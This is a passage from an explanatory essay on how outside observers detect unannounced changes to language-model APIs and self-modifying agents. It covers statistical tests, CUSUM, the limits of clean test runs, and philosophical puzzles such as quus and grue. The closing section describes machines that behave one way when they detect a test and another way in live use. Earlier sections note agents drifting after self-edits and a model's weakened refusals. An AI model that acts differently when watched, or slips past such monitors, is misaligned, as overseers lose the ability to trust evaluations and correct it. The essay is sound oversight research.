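Even a reply to "x" could reveal extra training on legal documents, for example, because training and compression typically alter weights throughout the model. This slightly shifts the probabilities of almost everything it might write.

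To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, 290 in all. They trained some variants for 1 to 512 extra steps, and in others they removed weights or added random noise to the weights. They evaluated each method by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

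| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one answer per prompt every hour. Each test used ten answers per prompt from each version, so collecting the new batch at that rate would take ten hours.

Log-probability tracking has only a small lead over the algebra questions, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944). Its low price and sensitivity to small changes are stronger arguments for using it. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be removed and Model Equality Testing about one in two. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute and changes the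 weights much less.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these affected open models, which users might expect to stay the same. Nobody outside the companies could check these results. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

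The method also depends on providers' cooperation. Only 23% of working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out single-token requests there.

### Inputs where two answers tie

When a provider returns only text, the observer can choose inputs for which a small change in the model makes a large difference to the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these *border inputs* in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. For each one, two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the reply.

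Before it calculates probabilities, a model gives each token a score. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and the first leads the second by d, then at temperature T the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

At a tie, d is 0 and p is one half. Suppose a slight change to the weights moves d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 0.5025, and it would take a huge number of answers to notice the difference. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises to 0.73. At 0.001 it rises to 0.99995, so an input that used to give two answers equally often now almost always gives the same one.

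Most inputs don't behave like this. If the first token already led by 1, then at a temperature of 0.01 it was practically certain before the change and still is afterwards. Chauvin and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast. With two leading tokens, their measure of how detectable a small change is comes to

p(1 − p) · g² / T²,

where g is the rate at which the change moves the gap between the two scores. At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the measure grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the measure falls to zero.

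Exact ties are common in practice, although they should almost never occur if the scores can be any real numbers. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to small fluctuations in providers' arithmetic. Because ties are common, a simple search can find them. The observer sends thousands of one-token inputs, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps any that produces more than one answer. If an input has two equally likely answers, all three replies agree a quarter of the time, so the search catches about three quarters of the border inputs it tries.

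In a test of 131 endpoints serving 78 models from 34 providers, trying 1,000 inputs turned up at least one border input for 73% of the endpoints, and trying 2,000 did so for 76%. Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so an observer has to search separately for each model and may have to search again after a change.

To monitor an endpoint, the observer samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, then sends each one three times at every check. Even if the model hasn't changed, a border input will often give three identical answers by chance, so the method averages the differences from the reference over all five inputs. On altered versions of nine models, the method achieved an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, achieved 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

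In the live trial, which covered fewer endpoints than the search, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public list of changes, which said the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. This confirms that the method can detect a replaced model, but the evidence that it detects subtle changes still comes mainly from the laboratory.

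### Hardware and settings can look like a change

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the same prompts for every endpoint, so they don't have to search for new ones after a change. They send 800 short requests and convert the first token of each answer into a list of numbers, chosen so that related tokens get similar lists. These lists form a *fingerprint*, which they compare with later fingerprints using a permutation test. In a trial on a model they hosted themselves, they tested switches to another model, a newer version, different serving software and a compressed copy, and detected each with the next fingerprint. They had no false alarms, but needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

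In December 2025, the system detected a change in outputs at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Nobody had rewritten the model. An observer looking for self-modification could easily mistake such a change for it.

*API-TAIL* (2026) argues that honest providers should not be held to exact equality, because they choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. It reports that Model Equality Testing and a test based on ranking answers lost all their power when the alarm thresholds were adjusted to allow for these choices. Neither could detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model.

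API-TAIL calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look odd. When a cheaper model supplied 10% of the answers, the test's statistical power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of cheaper model and test conditions. The design is good for catching a provider that cheats on some requests. It is less suitable for detecting self-modification because it requires the advertised model's weights and corrects for batch-wide shifts, which may be the change the observer is looking for.

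A provider's version label may not help much either. OpenAI labels some responses with a system fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration that produced them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) collected 69,600 of these labels over two months by sending the same request to six model names. Even the most stable name, a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed, returned 37 different labels, and another returned 223. Log-probability tracking had found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints the year before. The two studies cover different periods, but they suggest that the labels often change for reasons that barely affect the answers.

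### Unannounced changes to Grok and Claude

xAI's chatbot on the social network X, Grok, had three incidents in 2025 in which changed instructions reached users. People made these changes, but an outside observer faced the same problem as with a program that changes itself, because the rule changed without notice.

According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, Grok briefly censored some sources in February, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change. In a statement published by VentureBeat, xAI said that another unauthorised edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In July, an update accidentally restored old instructions. They were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Users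 noticed the strange answers without any statistical test. But a monitor of the models that xAI sells to developers would probably have missed all three changes, because they affected the version of Grok on X.

The problems with Anthropic's Claude later that year were much harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers from 5 August. A routine adjustment on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two other faults. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

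A fault in 0.8% of requests is hard to find by sampling. Ten independent requests would have had an 8% chance of including at least one affected answer, and 200 would have had an 80% chance. Even then, the affected answer might have looked normal. The requests also weren't independent, because once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went to the same one. One user could therefore get many bad answers while another got none.

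The available tests are weak at detecting mixtures like this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied Model Equality Testing to batches in which some answers came from a compressed copy of the model. When the compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected the mixture no more often than its false-alarm rate.

In spring 2026, faults affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the models sold to developers stayed the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and a test that always began a new session could not have found it.

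In April, Anthropic also added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them. Small drops take many questions to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67% correct would require about 3,800 questions before the change and another 3,800 different questions after it.

Records of ordinary use can reveal changes that planned tests miss. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. The analysis found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem before editing the code to editing it straight away. Anthropic's account broadly matches these symptoms but does not confirm every claim in the analysis. Such sessions cover long, interrupted work, which a short list of test questions would not.

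### Testing repeatedly

An observer who doesn't know when a change might happen has to keep testing, but hourly tests with a 1% false-alarm rate give about 88 false alarms a year on a system that never changes. The live trial of log-probability tracking covered the equivalent of 42.8 years of monitoring one endpoint, so at that rate it would have produced about 3,700 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, recording a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

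An observer who tests once an hour could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.05/8,760, or about 6 in a million. But with ten answers in each batch, no change, however large, would then set off the alarm. There are only 184,756 ways to divide twenty answers into two groups of ten, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below about 11 in a million.

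A better approach is to add up evidence over time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced a method for this in 1954, the *cumulative sum* or *CUSUM*. Let p₀(x) be the probability of answer x before the change and p₁(x) its probability afterwards. The observer starts with W₀ = 0 and updates the sum after each answer:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ))).

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h. Suppose the change would move the frequency of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6. Each "yes" adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, to W, and each "no" subtracts 0.223. Before the change, W tends to fall by about 0.020 per answer, so it stays near zero, its minimum. After the change, it rises by about 0.020 per answer on average until it reaches h.

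*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the standard result for choosing h. If the observer wants an average of at least γ answers between false alarms, a threshold of ln γ is enough, and the average delay in detecting a change is then roughly

ln γ / D,

where D is the average rise per answer after the change. (D is also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) For one false alarm per 10,000 queries, the delay in the example is ln(10,000)/0.020, or about 460 queries. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), CUSUM is exactly optimal, in that no other method with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

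The delay depends heavily on the size of the change.

| Frequency of "yes" after the change (0.5 before) | D | Approximate delay in queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 46,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 460 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 13 |

In the last row, the program used to return two answers equally often for a border input and now returns only one. Border inputs are efficient probes because they can reveal this kind of change.

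The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay. Allowing one false alarm per million queries instead of one per 10,000 increases the delay in the example from about 460 queries to about 690. Sending queries faster shortens the delay in days but makes false alarms more frequent. At one query an hour, 460 queries take 19 days and false alarms come about once every 14 months. At ten an hour, the delay falls to two days, but false alarms come about every six weeks.

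CUSUM also estimates when the change happened, by taking the point just after the sum was last at zero. The observer can use this estimate in place of the missing version number before relearning the rule. For a change as small as the one in the example, the estimate could easily be off by dozens of queries.

The main difficulty is that the formula requires p₁, and an observer of a self-modifying system rarely knows what the next rule will be. If the observer sets p₁ to 0.6, expecting a rise, and the frequency falls to 0.4 instead, the sum drops even faster than before and the alarm may never sound. A second sum designed to detect a fall would solve this, but a small change can still go undetected by both. If the frequency rises only to 0.55, a sum designed for 0.6 has almost no upward trend.

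Leshin and colleagues test for change without specifying the new distribution. They compare each new fingerprint with the original and convert the p-values into *e-values*, which average at most 1 if nothing has changed. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the system has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. If nothing has changed, somebody who keeps reinvesting the winnings has at most a 1% chance of ever turning one dollar into a hundred. A hundredfold gain is therefore good evidence of change, however often the observer checks.

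### Changes that the tests miss

An observer cannot tell from an alarm alone what changed or why, because new weights, different instructions, a hardware switch and a move to another hidden state can all shift the answers in similar ways. In one of the changes that log-probability tracking found, the probabilities stayed the same but were attached to different tokens, probably because the provider had changed how the software splits text into tokens. In most cases, though, the observer can only treat the alarm as a reason to investigate further.

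The tests are best at detecting changes that affect everything a model writes. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on programming examples, then compared its continuations of Wikipedia text with the original model's. Their test detected the difference more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although the training had nothing to do with Wikipedia.

A change to an agent's memory may have a much narrower effect. If the agent's software adds the whole memory file to every request, even the reply to "x" could shift. If the software looks up only the entries relevant to each request, "x" will probably retrieve none, and the reply will stay the same. An edit to one branch of the agent's code has no effect until an input reaches that branch. If the parity machine's modification affected only its answer to 62, repeated tests on 4 would never reveal the change.

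Choosing the right questions can therefore matter more than asking many. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied refused nearly all harmful requests at first, but only about half once it had built up a memory. An observer who asked only about arithmetic might never have detected this change, but one who was already sending harmful requests would have detected it after about six, according to the CUSUM formula with one false alarm allowed per 10,000 queries.

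Comparing behaviour can also reveal changes that comparing files would miss. In *Layered Mutability*, the agent's score for a blunt, decisive style rose from 2.0 to 7.0, and was still 5.4 after the experimenter undid the edit to its instructions. About two thirds of the shift remained, even though the instruction file was the same as at the start. The difference is large, although the experiment had only five tasks and used a language model as judge.

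Even developers with full access can miss narrow changes. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a safeguard that reruns every stored test case under an agent's current rules and reports any case whose score has fallen too far. It detects only declines that those cases cover. Tests for equal distributions have a similar limit. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass does not prove the reseller is serving the right model, because it covers only the samples tested.

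Gradual changes can also escape detection, depending on what the observer uses for comparison. The live trial of log-probability tracking compared each day's answers with the previous day's, so a model that drifted a little every day might never have triggered an alert. Leshin and colleagues' method keeps the original fingerprint until it detects a change, so small differences from that fingerprint can add up.

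A temporary change can end before anyone tests for it. Grok's July instructions were live for 16 hours, so a single daily check at a random time would have had a one-in-three chance of missing them. The live trial of border inputs counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would have ignored these instructions even if it had checked during those hours. Ristea and Mavroudis note that in April 2025, OpenAI took four days to reverse an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. A self-modifying system could change and change back much faster. If it followed a new rule for 300 queries and then restored the old one, a monitor that needs 460 queries to detect the difference would usually miss it.

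## How far agreement with a hypothesis confirms it

When a system has matched every prediction and no test has detected a change, it is natural to conclude that it follows the rule R behind the predictions. The step from "it passed n tests of R" to "it follows R" depends on four premises:

- The tests cover the inputs that matter.
- One rule was in force throughout the tests.
- The same rule will stay in force afterwards.
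- Testing does not alter the behaviour.

The last premise fails for systems that behave differently when tested. The other three can fail even if testing has no effect at all.

### What a clean run establishes

Suppose for now that the rule never changes and that the observer draws test inputs at random from the mix the system will meet in use. If the system departs from R on a fraction p of these inputs, it will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. An observer who has seen n passes and no failures can therefore put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, since a higher rate would produce n straight passes less than 5% of the time.

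*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who report no complications. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate could still be 0.57%. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT test. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites in the review has 2,100.

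The bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the tests. An observer who draws numbers below 30 can test the parity machine thousands of times and learn nothing about 37. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Its method keeps an upper limit on the probability that the next input will reveal a new failure, and testing stops once the limit is low enough. The paper proves that this probability never rises during testing and eventually approaches zero, whatever the mix of inputs, but the result requires that the system stay the same. A system that rewrites itself can acquire new failures after testers have found all the old ones.

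If the rule changed during the tests, n passes still limit its average failure rate over the tests to about 3/n, as long as the changes did not depend on the test inputs. The current rate may be much higher. After 3,000 passes the average is below 0.1%, but at the same level of confidence the passes are also compatible with a rule that was perfect for 2,990 tests and wrong on a quarter of inputs for the last ten.

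### Quus and the inputs nobody has tried

The philosopher Saul Kripke's best-known example is a rule that matches addition on every case tried so far. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it, somebody who has only added small numbers works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so the right answer would be 5. Every earlier sum fits both rules, and testing larger numbers can't settle which one the person meant, because the sceptic can move the boundary beyond any sum the person could ever do.

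Kripke's sceptic grants complete knowledge of the person's behaviour and mind, and asks which fact makes "plus" the right interpretation of what the person means. An observer of a machine has an easier question, because one test shows what the machine outputs for 68 + 57. But machines that compute something like quus are common. A program that stores whole numbers in 16 bits will typically give −32,768 for 32,767 + 1, and a million tests with small numbers would not reveal this.

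It is harder to decide whether such an answer is a mistake. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out Kripke's view that a machine can malfunction only relative to the program it is supposed to be running. The paper's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. A machine that returns zero above the limit could be a faulty multiplier or a working nultiplier, and its physical properties don't determine which. People normally settle this by asking what the designer intended.

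The designer's intentions are a less useful standard after a program modifies itself, because they concerned the original program. For example, the designers of the customer-service agent that wrote itself a bulk-email skill never decided what that skill should do. An observer can find out what the agent now does, but needs another standard, such as a written specification, to judge whether that behaviour is right or wrong.

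### Grue and the future

Quus casts doubt on the premise that the tests cover the inputs that matter, and Nelson Goodman's "grue", from 1955, does the same for the premise that the rule will stay the same. An object is grue if someone examines it before a set time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All the emeralds examined before t are green, so they are also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they predict different colours for the next emerald dug up after t.

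The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why mentioning a time doesn't set "grue" apart from "green". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise, the reverse of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen".

No emerald changes colour in Goodman's example, but a machine can change its rule, which makes the two hypotheses less symmetrical. A parity machine that switches from the even rule to the odd rule after its t-th input needs t + 1 states, while one that always follows the even rule needs only one. A speaker of the grue language could describe the switching machine as giving the "same" answer throughout, but an engineer would still have to build a counter into it. Goodman could object that "the same signal" is also an expression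 in our language. Still, the counter gives an observer some reason to regard the machine that never switches as simpler.

### Simplicity and entrenchment

Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, and the philosophical problem is to explain why we are right not to. But a self-modifying machine may well switch its behaviour at time t, since one line of code that compares the date with t is enough. The observer therefore needs an estimate of how likely a switch is, which a general argument for ignoring switches can't provide.

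One such argument appeals to simplicity. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas "quadding is worse by a disjunction". A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports the objection that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses to see which is simplest. This objection doesn't apply to someone observing a machine, who does have to compare hypotheses.

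Simplicity gives only limited support to the hypothesis that the machine has no switch. One way to measure that support is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit its programme needs. Suppose a trigger and a second rule add 20 bits to the parity machine's programme. Any particular trigger, such as 37, then starts out about a million times less probable than no trigger. But there are a hundred possible triggers, so the probability that one of them exists is only about 10,000 times smaller than the probability that none does. Allowing for longer triggers, counters and clocks reduces the gap further. Simplicity therefore counts more heavily against any particular switch than against there being a switch at all. Passing tests doesn't help to rule out a switch that hasn't happened yet, because the two hypotheses predict the same answers until it does.

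If the observer knows that the system can edit itself, the simpler hypothesis may even be that it will change. The coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues studied had tools for rewriting its own code and was instructed to improve it. An observer who predicts that such an agent will never change has to add something to the description, such as a fault that disables the tools.

Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses have equally good records, we should prefer the one whose terms people have used more often in past predictions. This favours "green", which has a long history of such use, over "grue", which has none. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this does not adequately solve the original problem. Entrenchment works even less well for software, because people constantly make predictions using terms such as "since the last update" and "in version 2". "It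 follows R until the next update" is therefore about as well entrenched as "it follows R".

Goodman called a hypothesis *nonprojectible* if it conflicts with another hypothesis and both have supporting evidence, no counterexamples and some untested cases, but neither is better entrenched. The tied hypotheses here seem to be nonprojectible.

Records of similar systems are more useful. For example, the live trial of log-probability tracking found about one suspected change in every 10,000 hourly checks. That trial covered commercial models, which their providers can change at any time, so the rate may be quite different for an agent that rewrites itself. But it is at least an estimate of the quantity the observer needs.

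### How old passes lose value

Let h be the probability that the rule changes at any one interaction. An observer who relies on the last w tests, all of them passes, faces two risks. The rule may have been the same throughout and fail too rarely to have shown up, which gives the familiar 3/w. Or the rule may have changed at some point during those tests, which has a probability of at most hw. Adding the two gives a rough bound on the chance that the next prediction will fail:

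3/w + hw.

As w grows, the first part shrinks and the second grows. The total is smallest when they are equal, at w = √(3/h), where it is 2√(3h). The results below use h = 0.0001, as in the trial.

| Tests counted (w) | 3/w | hw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| 173 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.301 |

If the rule were constant, 3,000 passes would put the failure rate below 0.1%. Because this program can change its rule, the observer can't get the bound below about 3.5%, and reaches that only by ignoring everything before the last 173 tests. The calculation is only an illustration, because it adds a confidence limit to a probability and assumes the worst case, in which any new rule always fails.

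Changes have to become four times rarer to halve the bound. A bound of 1% would require a system that changes no more than once in 120,000 interactions.

Faster testing can help if changes depend on time. At one test an hour, the best window covers about a week. If the observer sends 100 tests an hour and changes remain as frequent per hour, h falls to 0.000001 per test. The best window is then 1,732 tests, or about 17 hours, and the bound falls to 0.35%. If the interactions cause the changes, faster testing only makes the changes happen sooner.

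### Tracking a drifting rule

Learning theorists have proved results of a similar form. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) imagine a Rip van Winkle who wakes at intervals. Each time, he receives a random input, predicts whether the current rule answers yes or no, and then learns the true answer. The rule may change while he sleeps, but the old and new rules can disagree on at most a fraction Δ of inputs. They ask how large Δ can be if Rip is to be wrong at most a fraction ε of the time.

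How far agreement confirms a hypothesis depends on how varied the possible rules are. The standard measure of this variety is the *VC dimension*, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible pattern of answers comes from some rule in the class. If the parity machine could follow any yes-or-no rule for its hundred numbers, d would be 100. If it could only follow rules such as "yes to everything above 40", with other limits allowed in place of 40, d would be 1.

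Helmbold and Long's method keeps only the most recent examples, about (d/ε) log(1/ε) of them, and predicts with the rule that disagrees with the fewest. They proved that the method succeeds as long as Δ is at most a constant times

ε² / (d ln(1/ε)).

The error therefore grows roughly as √(dΔ), much as the bound in the illustration grows as the square root of h.

They also proved that no method can do much better for some common classes of rules. They imagine a set of dusty roads with a water truck moving slowly along each. Each truck is equally likely to be spraying or empty. The observer repeatedly picks a random point, guesses whether it is wet, and then looks. Points ahead of a truck are dry, and once the observer has looked at one point behind a truck, the rest of that road is easy to predict. But the observer's first guess behind each truck has an even chance of being wrong, and the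 faster the trucks move, the more road they cover before the observer has looked behind them all. With 100 roads, and trucks that together cover 0.01% of the total length between guesses, no method can guarantee an error rate below about 1.4%. A system that gradually rewrote its answers to more and more inputs would cause the same difficulty.

Self-modification can also replace a whole rule at once. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, cover rules that move by different amounts at different times, including occasional large jumps. For a window of the last m examples, their bound on the error is, up to a constant factor and a small term for the level of confidence,

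(average drift since those examples) + d ln(m/d) / m,

and the method does about as well as the best choice of m would allow. The first term plays the part of hw and the second that of 3/w. The second is larger because the learner has to find the rule, whereas the observer in the illustration only tests one.

Their method looks for the longest recent stretch of examples that a single rule can explain with few mistakes, without needing to know how fast the rule is changing. Once the parity machine has been following the odd rule for a while, that stretch will begin around the time of the switch. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) achieves something similar when no rule in the class fits exactly. An observer who already has a hypothesis and only wants to know how reliable it is now could use the method in *Model Assessment and Selection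 under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024), which chooses how much past data to use in estimating a given model's current error.

Randomness in the answers makes tracking harder when computing is limited. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, study rules that add up weighted features of the input and answer yes if the total is positive, with some answers flipped at random. With unlimited computing, the extra error caused by drift still grows as the square root of Δ. With their fast algorithm, it grows as the cube root, and they give evidence that no fast algorithm can do better. If Δ is one in a million, the square root is 0.001 and the cube root is 0.01.

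All these guarantees have a weakness when applied to self-modifying systems. Helmbold and Long, like Hanneke and colleagues, assume that the sequence of rules is fixed before anyone draws the examples. The parity machine violates this assumption because its rule changes in response to an input. For example, a machine could reverse its answer to each number immediately after giving it. Each reversal would affect only 1% of inputs, but the answer just given would always be wrong at the next step. If the machine instead reversed its answer to a random number each time, the answer just given would still be right 99% of the time.

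### What a failed prediction refutes

A failed prediction does not by itself show that R is wrong, even though a single counterexample is enough to refute "always". The prediction came from R together with the assumption that nothing had changed, and either could be wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, including assumptions about the instruments. A failed prediction shows that something in the combination is wrong, but not what.

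Astronomers have dealt with this problem with mixed success. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. There was no such planet, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit.

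The observer of the parity machine faced the same choice at step 5, when the machine answered no to 80. Either "yes to even numbers" had been wrong all along, with 80 as an exception, or it had been right until something changed.

The same test results can favour either a fixed rule with exceptions or a change in the program, depending on what the observer believed about exceptions before testing. Suppose a system passes 500 random tests of rule R and fails the next. It may follow a fixed rule that departs from R on a fraction p of inputs. Or it may have followed R exactly until a change, which had a probability of 0.0001 at each interaction and left it disagreeing with R on half of all inputs. If p is 1/501, the value that fits best, these results are about eight times more likely under the fixed rule. But if the observer initially considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely,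 they are about 24 times more likely under the change.

An observer could abuse this to protect R for ever, by blaming each new failure on another change. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that people can keep any belief if they are willing to adjust enough of their others, though they usually prefer the smallest adjustment that works. The proposal of an eighth planet was more than an excuse because it predicted where astronomers would find the planet. A claim that the programme has changed is likewise useful only if it makes new predictions, for example that some of the old answers will now be different.

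### Telling an exception from a change

The quickest check is to send the same question again immediately, before other interactions give the rule more chances to change. If the parity machine gives random wrong answers one time in twenty, the chance that three repeats are all wrong by accident is one in 8,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses repetition to estimate how often a language model fails, then multiplies that rate by the expected number of queries. A failure rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 failures in a million queries. The paper notes that this assumes independent answers under fixed conditions. An agent that saves each exchange to memory may not meet this assumption, since the first exchange is already in its memory when the second request arrives.

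The observer can distinguish a permanent exception from a lasting change by resending old questions that the system used to answer as R predicts, which repeating 80 alone can't do. Those answers should stay the same if 80 was always an exception, but some should differ if the rule has changed. If a change affects half of all answers, an observer who resends five old questions chosen at random has only a 3% chance of missing it. If it affects 1% of them, the observer needs to resend 299 to reduce that chance to 5%.

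Choosing the question carefully can save most of this work. After step 5 of the parity transcript, either a fixed rule ("no to numbers ending in 7 or 0, yes to the rest") or a switch to the odd rule could explain the answers. At step 6 the observer sent 15, which couldn't show which explanation was right because both predict yes. At step 7 the observer sent 4, for which the fixed rule predicts yes and the odd rule predicts no. The program answered no, which contradicted the fixed rule.

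The observer can also test a hypothesis about how the programme changes. Suppose an agent seems to revise its instructions only during a nightly maintenance hour. If changes were equally likely at any time of day, the chance that three in a row would fall within that hour is one in 13,824. An observer who accepts the hypothesis can give full weight to every test since the last maintenance. A thousand passes since then would put the failure rate below 0.3% until the next maintenance.

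Without such a pattern, an observer can still estimate how often changes occur. If 30,000 interactions pass without one, the 3/n formula puts h below 0.0001, provided that the observer would have noticed any change and that h is constant. The second condition again assumes constancy, this time in the process that changes the rules. That assumption could fail for the hyperagents that can edit the part of themselves that makes modifications. One such edit could end a maintenance schedule that had held for a year.

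## Systems that behave differently when tested

Testing can alter a system's behaviour by changing its stored programme. The number 37 does this to the parity machine, and a tester's messages do it to an agent that saves them to memory. An experiment can also alter a machine's state without changing its programme, as Moore found.

The premise can also fail when the programme doesn't change. A fixed rule may respond to signs of testing. For example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced emissions only then. A system may also infer from many small clues that somebody is testing it, even if none of those clues is written into its programme.

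Suppose every session with a parity machine opens with a label, "test" or "live", and consider four versions of the machine. The first always applies the even rule. The second starts with the odd rule and permanently overwrites it with the even rule when it first reads "test". The third has a fixed program that applies the even rule in test sessions and the odd rule in live ones. The fourth has no instruction about the label. It uses all its input, including the label and the order of the numbers, to estimate how likely the session is to be a test, and applies the even rule if a test seems more likely than not.

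| Machine | Live session before any test | Test session | Live session after a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the even rule | even | even | even |
| Rewrites itself when tested | odd | even | even |
| Responds to the label | odd | even | odd |
| Infers that it is in a test | odd | even | odd |

All four machines follow the even rule in test sessions, so no number of test sessions can tell them apart. A live session before the first test would distinguish the machine that always follows the even rule from the other three. After a test, a live session would no longer distinguish it from the machine that rewrote itself, because both now follow the even rule in live sessions too.

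The third and fourth machines match in every column. An observer could try to separate them by varying the label and the order of the numbers independently, since only the fourth responds to the order. But a fixed programme can also combine clues, so a large enough table of fixed responses would give the same answers as the fourth machine, which makes inferences. The distinction still matters to a tester, because removing the label would make the third machine behave in tests as it does in use, while the fourth could still use the remaining clues.

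### What passing a test identifies

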